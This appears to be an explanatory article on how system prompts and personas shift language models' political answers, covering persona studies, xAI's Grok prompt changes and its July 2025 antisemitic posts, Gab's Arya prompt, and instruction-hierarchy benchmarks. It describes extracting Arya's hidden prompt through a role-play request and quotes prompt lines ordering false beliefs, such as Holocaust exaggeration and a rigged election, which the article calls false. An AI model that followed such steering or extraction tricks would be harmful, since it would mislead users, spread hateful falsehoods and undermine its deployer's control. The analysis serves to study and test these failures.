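These shifts are large. Cohen's d divides a shift by the standard deviation of positions across personas, and social scientists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. For Qwen2.5-72B under the right-authoritarian label, d was 4.7 on the economic scale and 5.7 on the social scale.

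The models' left-libertarian starting point helps explain why the right-authoritarian label moved most of them further. It doesn't explain why three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, moved right when given a label meant to move them left. All three models with at least 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) moved in the requested direction. Bernardelle and colleagues leave the cause of the reversals open. A deployer who uses a small model to save money can't assume that a political instruction will even move answers in the requested direction.

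### Topics that move together

A steering instruction can also change answers on subjects it doesn't cover. In a follow-up test, Bućan and colleagues wrote four personas with positions on economics and government power but none on tradition and progress. The authoritarian-right persona moved all seven models to the traditional side of the society scale, with scores from 20 to 39. The other three personas left every model above 60, on the progressive side. Someone who asks for a model that favours free markets and strong government may therefore also get more traditional answers about family or religion.

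Combinations that cut across these familiar groupings are harder to produce. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. They used 300 variations of prompt wording and format for each condition, and placed the persona directly before the question. Personas could move many models a long way. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 on the economic scale without a persona, +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.4 as a Marxist.

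The exception was the authoritarian-left persona, for which the models usually gave left-wing answers on economic items but did no better than chance at giving authoritarian answers on social items. Excluding the smallest model, which answered at chance level throughout, the models' most likely answer pointed in the requested direction on average 74% of the time on economic items and 48% on social items, where chance would give 50%. The models very rarely refused. In one written answer, Gemma 3 27B opposed "an eye for an eye", arguing that society should rehabilitate offenders and tackle the conditions that lead to crime. Socialists do hold this view, so the problem may lie partly in how the test defines an authoritarian leftist.

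Naming an occupation in a prompt can shift a model's answers politically. Before adding any labels, Bernardelle and colleagues found that personas connected with history produced answers further to the left, and personas connected with business produced answers further to the right. The differences were mostly on a few items, such as whether companies need regulation and whether it is regrettable that drinking water is a branded product. Some of the descriptions contained political cues of their own, so the occupations may not account for the whole difference. Still, a line such as "you are an experienced business adviser" is worth testing for political effects if users will ask the model about taxes.

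An instruction that moves a model's questionnaire answers won't necessarily move its other answers as far. Debevc and colleagues also had their models judge whether posts were hate speech, and found that the political persona had a modest effect on the probability a model assigned, similar to the effects of the instruction phrasing, the surrounding context and the wording of the persona. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites work by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A deployer should therefore test a steering instruction on the kinds of request its users actually make.

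### What happens when the prompt asks for the centre

Debevc and colleagues found that models given a centrist persona stayed close to their default positions. A company worried about a left-leaning default may not be able to fix it just by telling the model to be a centrist.

| Gemma 3 27B | No persona | Centrist persona |
|---|---|---|
| Economic items answered "strongly" | 61% | 21% |
| Economic items answered in the left-wing direction | 71% | 64% |
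| Social items answered "strongly" | 57% | 26% |
| Social items answered in the libertarian direction | 70% | 71% |

The persona made the model's answers much less emphatic, but they leaned in the same direction nearly as often. The model moved from "strongly agree" to "agree" but rarely from "agree" to "disagree". A reader would probably find the answers with the persona more moderate and could easily miss that the model still took the same side on most items.

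Debevc and colleagues suggest that models in effect treat their default stance as centrist. The measurements also fit a simpler explanation, that the word "centrist" mainly prompts cautious language. A score near the centre of the compass can also result from random answers, which average out to the middle. Gemma 3 1B scored near the centre under every persona because its answers had no consistent relation to the questions. A reader who sees only the average position could mistake such a model for a neutral one.

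A centrist persona differs from a neutrality instruction because a centrist holds middle-of-the-road views, while an impartial assistant might set out both sides' arguments and endorse neither. The result is still a reason to check whether "be balanced" has changed the content of answers or just their tone.

### The language of the prompt

A system prompt written and tested in one language may produce different results in another. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, most of them international disputes. The researchers first established each model's stance with direct questions in English. They then tried four changes: adding an argument for the other side, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question, and translating it into the languages of the countries involved.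 These changes show how stable a model's stance is before a prompt writer tries to move it, though none of them was a system prompt or a persona.

Two models couldn't answer the translated questions. Among the other seven, translation changed the most stances.

| Change | Stances changed | Cases tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the question | 30 | 126 | 24% |
| Arguing for the other side | 27 | 168 | 16% |
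| Arguing for both sides | 25 | 168 | 15% |
| Reversing the question | 15 | 168 | 9% |

Translation's lead is smaller than it looks. The researchers translated questions on only 18 of the issues. Seven of those involved countries with different languages, and the researchers counted a change if the answer in either language differed from the English one, so translation had two chances to change the answer. Excluding translation, arguing for the other side had the largest effect across all nine models, with 45 changes, including 14 from Mistral.

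Some of the changes favored the country whose language was used. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece in the Aegean Islands dispute when asked in Greek, and Turkey when asked in Turkish. Alali and colleagues think that a question in Turkish makes the model rely more on Turkish training text, where support for Turkey's position is more common. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the training text.

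In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of the changes affected the model's stance. No model changed its view that Palestinians are oppressed or that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues, while Mistral-7B changed on 19. A writer whose instruction shifts one model's stance on one issue therefore can't assume that other issues or models will be as easy to shift.

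### A test of successive Grok prompts

In 2025 xAI repeatedly rewrote the system prompt for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, after its owner Elon Musk complained about the answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, New York Times reporters measured the effects by sending Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API and the system prompts that xAI had introduced on different dates.

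When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the 16 May prompt said it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. By 6 July, xAI had told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, and it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. On 8 July, Grok said there were potentially infinite genders. On 11 July, xAI told it not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and with this new prompt it said there were only two.

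By 11 July, the changes had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, moved to the left. The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on social topics, but this describes the answers' position, not the direction they had moved. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also reports that social answers became more left-wing and that the gap between subjects widened.

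The counts don't show how far any answer moved, since a slight change of emphasis and a complete reversal each count as one question.

If the API supplied the same underlying model each time, the differences between versions came from the system prompt, apart from ordinary variation between answers. A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This supports The Decoder's conclusion that the public version's slant came from deliberate choices about the prompt.

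Observations of the public chatbot are harder to interpret. WUSF (2025) reports that a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix this by morning, and the new answer was "low fertility rates". The prompt may have changed, but something else may have influenced the answer. In early July, according to heise, Grok sometimes looked up what Musk had said on a topic before it answered.

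### Why a short phrase can have wide effects

The instructions to Grok were short and named no party or policy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt after xAI changes its internal instructions* that one of them told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. A set of such phrases coincided with changes in answers about economics, gender and political violence, even though a person might read this one as advice about checking sources.

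The likely reason is that an instruction selects among styles and viewpoints the model learned in training. The training text includes the work of journalists, activists, comedians and anonymous commenters, and each kind of writer tends to use certain phrases and hold certain opinions. When a phrase appears in the prompt, continuations that resemble the text around that phrase become more probable. "Politically incorrect" appears in discussions of unpopular statistics, but also beside ethnic jokes and insults. Someone who adds it to a prompt may want only the frankness, but nothing in the phrase excludes the rest. (Grok's antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025 came two days after xAI added it.)

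Three measurements support this explanation but don't prove it. The first is how far answers move on subjects that a persona never mentions. The second is how similarly different companies' models respond. Bućan and colleagues measured how far a persona moved each model's answer to each question, then compared these shifts between models. The average rank correlation was 0.79 under the most extreme authoritarian persona and 0.46 under the mildest. A correlation of 1 would mean that the questions fell in the same order, by size and direction of movement, for every model. Under the most extreme persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three-quarters of the questions.

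This agreement could come from similar training text, similar instruction training, or companies training their models on each other's outputs. Bućan and colleagues could see only the models' answers, so they couldn't tell these causes apart. They cite research by Kim, Evans and Schein, which found that political viewpoint corresponds to roughly linear directions in models' internal activations. If a phrase shifts the activations along such a direction, answers to many questions would change together.

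The third piece of evidence is a phrase that had broad effects by accident. One of the prompt variations used by Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", but didn't recommend any political position. When models wrote out their answers before choosing a label, this line raised their agreement with a statement of racial superiority by 1.3 steps on a four-option scale. Agreement that one-party states have an advantage rose by 1.2 steps, as did agreement with astrology. The researchers picked out these changes after seeing the results because they were the largest. The line may have worked literally, by discouraging models from contradicting whatever statement they received.

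A single set of right-wing associations doesn't fully explain the Grok results, because some social answers moved left. Distrust of official sources may bring out several kinds of anti-establishment opinion, but no one has tested this. The Times measured a change in answers when the prompt changed, and learned associations are an inferred explanation for that change. This explanation is more useful as a warning to test unrelated topics than as a way to predict the results.

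### Naming the behaviour instead of the ideal

"Be politically neutral" has a milder form of the same weakness as "be politically incorrect". It names an ideal and leaves the model to fill in the content from its training. The model might only soften the wording of the same opinion, as with the centrist persona.

A system prompt can instead describe what the answer should contain. Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude took this approach in a section on even-handedness that the company added in late 2025. The section's main instructions can easily be compared with the vaguer wording they could replace.

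| Vague wording | What Claude's prompt asks for | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Be unbiased" | When a user asks for an argument, give the best case that the position's defenders would make, even if Claude disagrees with it | Request the argument for each side and compare |
| "Be balanced" | End such a piece with opposing perspectives or disputes about the evidence | Look for them at the end |
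| "Don't push an agenda" | Be cautious about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics, and offer a fair overview of the positions instead | Ask for Claude's opinion |
| "Be respectful" | Treat political questions as sincere, even when the wording is inflammatory | Ask the same question politely and angrily |

The text also says Claude shouldn't decline to present arguments because of possible harm, except for very extreme positions such as those advocating targeted political violence. An instruction to "avoid harmful content" would leave the threshold for refusing to the model, which could set it differently for each side.

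Specific wording also makes an instruction's trade-offs visible. For example, telling Claude to end a campaign speech with objections should raise the share of its answers that acknowledge opposing perspectives in Anthropic's own test, but the Center for AI Safety's helpfulness judge might score the speech lower for including them. A company can discuss whether that trade-off is worthwhile, but would have missed it if the instruction had only said "balanced".

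The model still has to decide which topics are contested and what counts as the best case for a position. The prompt's writer could leave less to the model's judgement by adding examples, such as classing the existence of human-caused climate change as a matter of evidence and the right level of a carbon tax as a matter of debate. But each example makes the prompt longer and may fit new cases badly.

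Clear wording makes an instruction easier to test, but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The closest evidence from the persona experiments comes from Debevc and colleagues, who compared short political labels with several-sentence descriptions of the persona's principles. The detailed descriptions usually moved answers further from the default in the larger models, but the extra detail made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

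## Finding instructions in the same prompt that contradict each other

An instruction can be clear on its own and still contradict another in the same prompt. For political neutrality, the conflict to look for is between an instruction to be neutral and one that steers the model toward a side, because a company can then advertise a chatbot as impartial while it argues for that side. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, put both kinds of instruction in the system prompt of Arya, the default character on a chatbot service it launched in January 2024.

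### Arya's list of beliefs

A user called mozz posted the fullest copy of Arya's prompt on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, in April 2024. In the prompt, Gab described Arya as an "uncensored, unbiased, and impartial assistant" and asked for multiple viewpoints on any topic. Further down, Gab listed things for Arya to believe, including that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated, climate change is a scam and the 2020 US election was rigged. All three claims are false. Gab also told Arya that it was against vaccines.

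The answers that reporters published followed the beliefs. Gilbert, in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, an article that WIRED ran in February 2024, quotes two of them. To a question about whether climate change is real, Arya replied, "No, climate change is a scam", which repeats the wording of the prompt. On the election it went slightly further than its instructions. Gab had told it that the vote was rigged, and it said that Donald Trump had won. Neither answer, as quoted, mentions another viewpoint. (The Holocaust denials in the article came from other Gab characters, one of them playing Adolf Hitler.)

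The April text contains several more conflicts, and they aren't all about political beliefs.

| Instruction | Conflicting instruction | A question that exposes the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Be unbiased and impartial | Believe that the 2020 election was rigged | Who won the 2020 election? |
| Present multiple viewpoints on any topic | Give conclusive answers without words such as "however" or "but" | Is nuclear power worth the risk? |
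| Never refuse or censor a request | Avoid any suggestion that a person can change sex | What is the case for legal gender recognition? |
| Write as if from a human perspective | Say that you are an assistant built by Gab AI | Are you a person? |

Whoever wrote the prompt may not have seen the political lines as a contradiction. One participant in mozz's thread argued that people, including those with racist opinions, generally regard their own opinions as unbiased. On that reading, "unbiased" meant free of the slant that Gab saw in other chatbots, and the list of beliefs explained what an unbiased assistant would think. Andrew Torba, Gab's founder, used the word differently when he told WIRED that the platform was unbiased because it allowed various views. Gab did offer left-wing characters, including a Joe Biden, so users could choose among slants, but having a range of characters doesn't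 make any one of them impartial.

### How far to trust the extracted text

Gab didn't publish the prompt. Users got it by asking Arya, and mozz did so by telling Arya to pretend to be an AI researcher who was trying to obtain it. A language model can generate a plausible but fake prompt when asked for one, so the text may not be the real prompt.

The text is unlikely to be invented, because other people in the thread got the same one. Two months earlier, WIRED had quoted five consecutive sentences about the Holocaust, vaccines, climate and the election in the same order and almost the same words. The text also ends with the date and time, which software commonly inserts into prompts.

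The two extractions differ elsewhere. WIRED quoted instructions to say "illegal aliens" and to discuss "the Jewish Question", and those instructions are not in the April text. Gab may have edited the prompt between the two extractions, or one of the copies may be incomplete. When mozz asked for the prompt in a different format, Arya stopped reproducing it in full.

The belief lines therefore have good support from two separate sources, but the only evidence for the neutrality lines is the forum copies, because WIRED's quotations don't include the words "unbiased" and "impartial". Arya's prompt may not have included the neutrality lines when it gave the answers about climate and the election. If it didn't, those answers show a model following a steering instruction that nothing else in the prompt contradicted.

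Another participant suggested that such a text might come about when a company keeps separate blocks of instructions, perhaps one for permitted opinions and one for free expression, and has software join them. Each block could make sense to the person who wrote it, even if nobody had read the whole prompt. This was a guess about Gab, but many services assemble prompts this way.

### Later versions of Arya

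On 12 July 2025, Gab began letting X users question Arya publicly. According to *Gab AI* (2025), an analysis by FCAS, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, the account produced more than 56,000 replies in a few weeks. They included claims that Jews control the media and doubts about the Holocaust death toll. Torba boasted at the time that Arya was the only model to land consistently in the right-wing quadrant of the political compass.

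A year later, two tests of Arya seemed to give conflicting results. In one, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen policy questions for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Half of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 40% for Grok 4.3 and 80% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

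A month later, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, published *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a test of ten chatbots in conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The researchers rated 162 of Arya's 180 responses as high-risk, compared with one in 30 responses from the mainstream systems.

The system prompt is one likely reason for the difference. Schaul queried the models through their APIs with his own prompt, which asked for no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and didn't mention politics. If that prompt replaced Gab's instructions, the Post measured the underlying model's default answers, and the left lean would resemble that of most other models. But Gab could have added its own instructions behind the API without the Post seeing them.

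The two results can also both be true of one chatbot. The Post asked about matters such as taxes and the electoral college, while the think tank tested whether a chatbot would go along with extremist claims. A model can favour taxing the rich and also endorse a conspiracy theory about Jews. Dukić and colleagues conclude that a model's design mattered more than users' prompts, but they count both training and system prompts as design, so their result can't show which made Arya so extreme.

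Gab has since released a newer Arya. According to *A.I. Hall of Horrors*, a post by deepd1ve on a partisan blog, the company ran the Post's questions on it and put the results on a promotional page. In the one answer quoted at length, Arya defends the electoral college as protection against "a simple majority's tyranny". An independent repeat of the test would be stronger evidence, because Gab ran this one itself and advertised the results.

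### Grok's instructions on neutrality

xAI's prompts for Grok are easier to study because the company has published them since May 2025, after an unauthorised edit caused a scandal. The first published version described Grok as "extremely skeptical", as TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added the lines about biased media and "politically incorrect" claims that the previous section described.

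The version that xAI published after Grok's antisemitic posts that month put such lines next to requests for neutrality. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes three of its instructions:

- For controversial questions that need a search, find sources that represent all parties, and assume that subjective viewpoints from the media and X users are biased.
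- Don't avoid politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supports them well.
- If a user tries to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok may ignore the restriction and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

These lines don't contradict each other as plainly as Arya's do. A careful researcher could consult every side, allow for bias in each source and report a well-supported finding that offends somebody. But two of the lines apply unevenly. Grok had to presume bias in the media and in X users, but xAI didn't mention think tanks, governments or campaign groups. Fortune (2025) describes an answer from July in which Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. We can't tell from one answer whether the line about the media caused this, but nothing in that line would have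 discouraged it.

The phrase "politically incorrect" is also slanted, since people mostly use it for remarks that offend progressives. The prompt doesn't similarly encourage Grok to report evidence that offends conservatives. An even-handed prompt would instruct Grok to report well-supported findings whichever side they offend.

### The failure of 7 and 8 July 2025

Users of X can tag Grok under a post, and it replies in public. The post, and often the surrounding thread, becomes part of the model's input. On 8 July these replies turned antisemitic. In one case, a troll account named Cindy Steinberg had insulted children who died in a flood in Texas. Grok replied that people with such surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism", and named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with the problem.

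xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, and the chronology by Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, give the following order of events.

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4–6 July | xAI adds the lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims |
| 7 July, about 11 pm Pacific time | A software update adds retired instructions to Grok's input |
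| 8 July | Grok posts antisemitic replies, and xAI disables it after the update has run for 16 hours |
| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", and releases Grok 4 |
| 11 July | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |

According to xAI, the update changed code that ran before the model and restored instructions the company no longer meant to use. Its engineers then ran ablations, removing one part at a time to see which mattered, and blamed three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the answer engaging.

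xAI says that these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances for the sake of an engaging reply, and to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already brought into the thread. That is a conflict between instructions about style and instructions about values. It would have been hard to spot on the page, because reflecting a post's tone does no harm when the post is a polite question about baseball. When the post is a racist provocation, no reply can both reflect it and reject it.

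xAI's explanation fits the timing, but the company released no figures from its ablations, and other causes are plausible. Musk said that users had manipulated an over-eager model. This is compatible with xAI's explanation, since the retired lines would have made Grok follow users' posts more closely. But manipulation can't be the whole cause, because Engadget reports that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without any prompting.

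The lines added over the weekend are another possible cause of the posts. They came only a day or so before the faulty update, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated by timing alone. xAI later published a prompt that still permitted politically incorrect claims if they were well supported by evidence, which suggests the company didn't think the permission was enough to cause the posts. Grok 4's prompt also had such a line, but Grok 4 was a different model, so its behaviour can't show whether the line contributed to the posts.

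Training probably supplied the content of the posts, since none of the three passages contains phrases such as "every damn time", an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that Grok had learned partly from X posts, many of which spread misinformation and conspiracy theories. Grok had also questioned the Holocaust's death toll in mid-May, but an unauthorised edit to its prompt that month makes this weak evidence about training. Training can't easily explain why the posts began on 8 July and not a week earlier.

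Most likely, training had made the model able to produce antisemitic text, users' posts prompted it to do so, and the retired instructions weakened whatever usually prevented it. The Decoder calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and blames Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model. That criticism is about why anyone wrote such instructions, which xAI did not explain in its statement. It called them "deprecated," which means only that it had stopped using them.

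The update's harmful lines came from a separate piece of code, so someone who looked for contradictions in the usual way, by reading the published prompt on 8 July, wouldn't have found them. A check for contradictions has to start from the complete text that reaches the model.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

Within days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. When someone asked for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict, and its log listed his stance as a source. It did the same for questions about abortion and US immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango.

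The prompt did not tell Grok 4 to search for Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI had told the model to seek sources that represented all parties and stakeholders. The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the searches, suggested that the model had linked the facts that it was Grok, that xAI had built it, and that Musk owned xAI, which would make Musk's views a reasonable guess at its own.

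The effect of rewording the question supports this explanation. When users replaced "Who do you support" with "Who should one support" under the same system prompt, Grok gave a longer answer with a range of sources and a table of arguments for and against. Only the first question was about Grok's own view, which xAI's instructions at that point didn't cover.

xAI later gave a similar explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes. The model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. A less innocent possibility is that xAI had trained Grok to agree with its owner, perhaps without meaning to. The company has published little about Grok's training, so outsiders can't rule this out. xAI did say on 13 July that a fix to the underlying model was in the works, which suggests that the prompt wasn't the only cause.

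On 15 July xAI added a line to the prompt saying that "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In a separate file, the company told the model not to search the web or X when asked about its own identity, behaviour or preferences. That change addressed another embarrassment, in which Grok had searched for its own surname and found a meme about "MechaHitler", a name it had given itself on 8 July.

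The repair may have introduced a new conflict. If a user asks "What do you think about abortion?", Grok is supposed to avoid searching because the question is about its preferences, but it is also supposed to search for sources from every side because the question is controversial. If both files reach the model together, it has to drop one instruction or find a compromise.

The original problem was a gap in the prompt, which the model filled with something it had learned elsewhere. Comparing the prompt's lines with one another wouldn't have found the gap, because it wasn't a contradiction. Testers can find gaps like this by asking the same question in several ways and checking which sources the model consults.

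### How a model can resolve a contradiction

An instruction hierarchy ranks text by its source, so it can't resolve a conflict between two lines of the same prompt. (The next section covers conflicts between the system prompt and the user.) A model can also answer without first detecting the conflict, because it predicts a continuation from all the lines together. The answer can take several forms.

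When a specific instruction contradicts a general one, the model may follow the specific one. Arya's climate answer is an example, if its prompt included the word "impartial" at the time. A plausible reason is that "climate change is a scam" is nearly a complete answer to one question, while "impartial" applies to every question and doesn't provide wording for any of them.

The model may instead combine the two by presenting both sides and then endorsing the one that the steering line favours. Readers can see this endorsement and discount it.

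A third outcome, which is harder to notice, is an answer that sounds neutral, with phrases such as "some argue" and "others disagree", but gives one side better arguments or treats a baseless claim as an open question. In May 2025, after the unauthorised edit, one of Grok's replies called the claim of "white genocide" in South Africa "highly debated" and reported views on both sides, although there is no evidence for the claim. In a related result, the centrist persona that Debevc and colleagues tested softened models' answers but rarely changed their direction.

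Finally, a model may obey one line in some answers and the other line in the rest. Small changes in a question can tip it either way. So can chance, because models usually pick each word partly at random. If a model gives a slanted answer in a share p of its runs, the probability that n runs all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a slant appears in one run out of five, a test of five runs will miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Getting that risk below 5% takes 14 runs. The Washington Post's test repeated each question five times, which is enough to catch a slant that appears in half the answers but not a rarer one.

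The Arya and Grok cases don't show how often each outcome occurs. Arya's published answers are anecdotes, and xAI reported its findings from the ablations but not the data behind them. Someone with a conflicting prompt therefore has to test it on the model that will use it.

### A worked check of a six-line prompt

Suppose that a regional newspaper wants a chatbot to answer readers' questions about local politics. Its editors write this invented prompt:

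1. You are an impartial assistant for readers of every political view.
2. On disputed questions, give the main arguments on each side.
3. Answer in no more than 50 words, without hedging.
4. Stand up for hard-pressed local taxpayers.
5. Match the tone of the reader's message.
6. Treat claims by campaign groups as unreliable.

The check begins by writing down when each line applies and what it demands.

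| Line | When it applies | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Always | Favour no political side |
| Balance | Disputed questions | Give each side's main arguments |
| Brevity | Always | Use at most 50 words and don't hedge |
| Taxpayers | Unclear, probably taxes and spending | Take the taxpayers' part |
| Tone | Always | Sound like the reader |
| Sources | Claims by campaign groups | Discount them |

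The taxpayer line already looks doubtful. The editors haven't stated when it applies, and bus passengers and council workers pay taxes too.

Next comes the search for questions on which the lines disagree. Let Aᵢ(x) be the set of answers to question x that satisfy line i. Two lines, i and j, conflict on x if no answer belongs to both sets:

Aᵢ(x) ∩ Aⱼ(x) = ∅

Six lines make 15 pairs, few enough to check by hand. For each pair, the editors try to think of a question where no answer could follow both lines. Most pairs look harmless, but the editors find four that conflict.

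| Lines | Question | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and taxpayers | Should the council raise property tax to pay for more buses? | The answer can't give both sides fairly and also take the taxpayers' part |
| Impartiality and taxpayers | The same question about buses | The answer can't take the taxpayers' part without favouring a political side |
| Impartiality and tone | Why do those parasites at the council keep robbing us? | An answer in the reader's tone would insult the council |
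| Balance and sources | Should the council close the high street to cars? | If only campaign groups have argued for closure, their side loses its arguments |

Checking instructions in pairs can miss a conflict among three of them. A model can give both sides of the bus question in 50 words, and it can cite sources in 50 words. But if the editors added a rule to cite a source for every argument, the model probably couldn't give both sides, cite a source for each argument and stay within 50 words.

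The editors then predict the answers to the bus question, so that they know what to look for when they run the test.

| Possible outcome | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| The taxpayer line prevails | No. Households are already stretched, and the council should look for savings first. |
| The balance line prevails | Supporters expect more frequent buses and less traffic. Opponents object to higher bills and doubt that enough people would use the service. |
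| A blend | More buses would help people without cars, but bills would rise. The council should look for savings first. |
| Neutral wording, slanted content | Opinions differ. Some people want more buses. Others point out that families are struggling, few people take the bus and the council wastes money. |

The model will probably follow the taxpayer line, because the question mentions a tax and the ban on hedging also favours a blunt verdict. It may also alternate between these answers, so one run isn't enough.

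To find out which line is responsible, the editors test four versions of the prompt, leaving the other lines unchanged. Suppose they ask the bus question 20 times with each version and score each answer from 0 (entirely for the tax rise) to 100 (entirely against it). The scores here are invented.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither line | 45 |
| Balance line only | 50 |
| Taxpayer line only | 85 |
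| Both lines | 70 |

With both lines, the average falls between the scores for each line alone, so the balance line weakens the steering but doesn't cancel it. The average would be the same whether all twenty answers blended the two instructions and scored about 70, or the model alternated between them, with roughly 43% of answers scoring 50 and 57% scoring 85. The editors have to look at each answer's score, because in the second case more than half of the readers would get an answer as slanted as they would without the balance line.

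Before they rewrite the prompt, the editors must decide whether they want an impartial assistant or one that campaigns for lower taxes. If they choose impartiality, they could write:

1. On disputed political questions, give the strongest arguments on each side at similar length, and don't recommend a side.
2. Use up to 150 words for disputed questions and up to 50 for others.
3. When a proposal changes a tax, state the cost to a typical household and what the money would pay for.
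4. Stay calm and friendly, whatever the tone of the reader's message.
5. Say who makes each argument, and check factual claims by campaign groups, businesses and the council to the same standard.
6. If these instructions conflict, follow the first one.

The new tax line still covers what a proposal will cost readers, which they legitimately want to know, but it now covers the benefits too. The sources line no longer singles out campaign groups. The final line gives the model a rule for handling conflicts that the editors have missed, though the model may not always follow it.

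The editors should rerun the old questions, along with reversed versions such as whether the council should cut property tax and run fewer buses. The rewrite also means they now have to decide what a "typical household" is. Otherwise the model might pick one that owns a large house or one that rents a small flat, and the cost of the tax rise will look quite different for each.

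## Checking what happens when users or other text pull against the prompt

The newspaper's rewritten prompt tells its chatbot to give the arguments on each side without recommending a side. Suppose a reader writes that she is a lifelong socialist, that the council has neglected the buses for years, and that she wants a straight answer. Her message enters the same sequence of tokens as the prompt, which may also include a profile she saved last month, a dozen earlier messages and a campaign group's web page. The editors need to know whether the chatbot still follows their instruction. Research on this question began with much simpler conflicts.

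### Early tests with formatting rules

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models pairs of formatting rules that no answer could satisfy together. For example, the system prompt required at least ten sentences, while the user asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. The researchers combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict and tested each combination in two versions, swapping which rule was in the system prompt, for 1,200 cases in total. A program checked which rule each answer obeyed.

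The models obeyed a rule 75% to 91% of the time when it was the only one they were given. When the rules conflicted, they obeyed the system prompt's rule much less often, from 9.6% of the time for Qwen to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Larger models weren't reliably better, since GPT-4o obeyed it 40.8% of the time, less often than GPT-4o mini. Telling GPT-4o that it must always follow the system prompt's rule raised its rate from 47% to 64% on the simplest prompts.

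In some of the remaining cases, the models followed neither the system prompt's rule nor the user's. They rarely pointed out the conflict. Llama 70B did so most often, in 20% of its answers, but even then it obeyed the system prompt less than a third of the time.

A model can also fail such a test because it is bad at the task. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) allowed for this by running 3,538 examples in three versions. The first put all the instructions in a single user message. The second divided them between the system prompt and other parts of the input without creating a conflict. The third added a conflicting request, such as asking for a Spanish translation when the system prompt told the model to list the verbs in a text. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the 13 models.

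| Model | One message | Divided, no conflict | Divided, with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

All four models could do the tasks, so most of the drop in the last column comes from the conflict. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o probably leads because OpenAI trained it on the instruction hierarchy. Even so, it scored only 49.5 on conflicts between formatting rules in a single exchange.

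### Newer models

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a study for the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 configurations of more recent models. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt's rule 84.6% of the time on average. GPT 5.4 did so 98.3% of the time and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. The scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones, partly because the newer test could count a refusal as obeying a prohibition.

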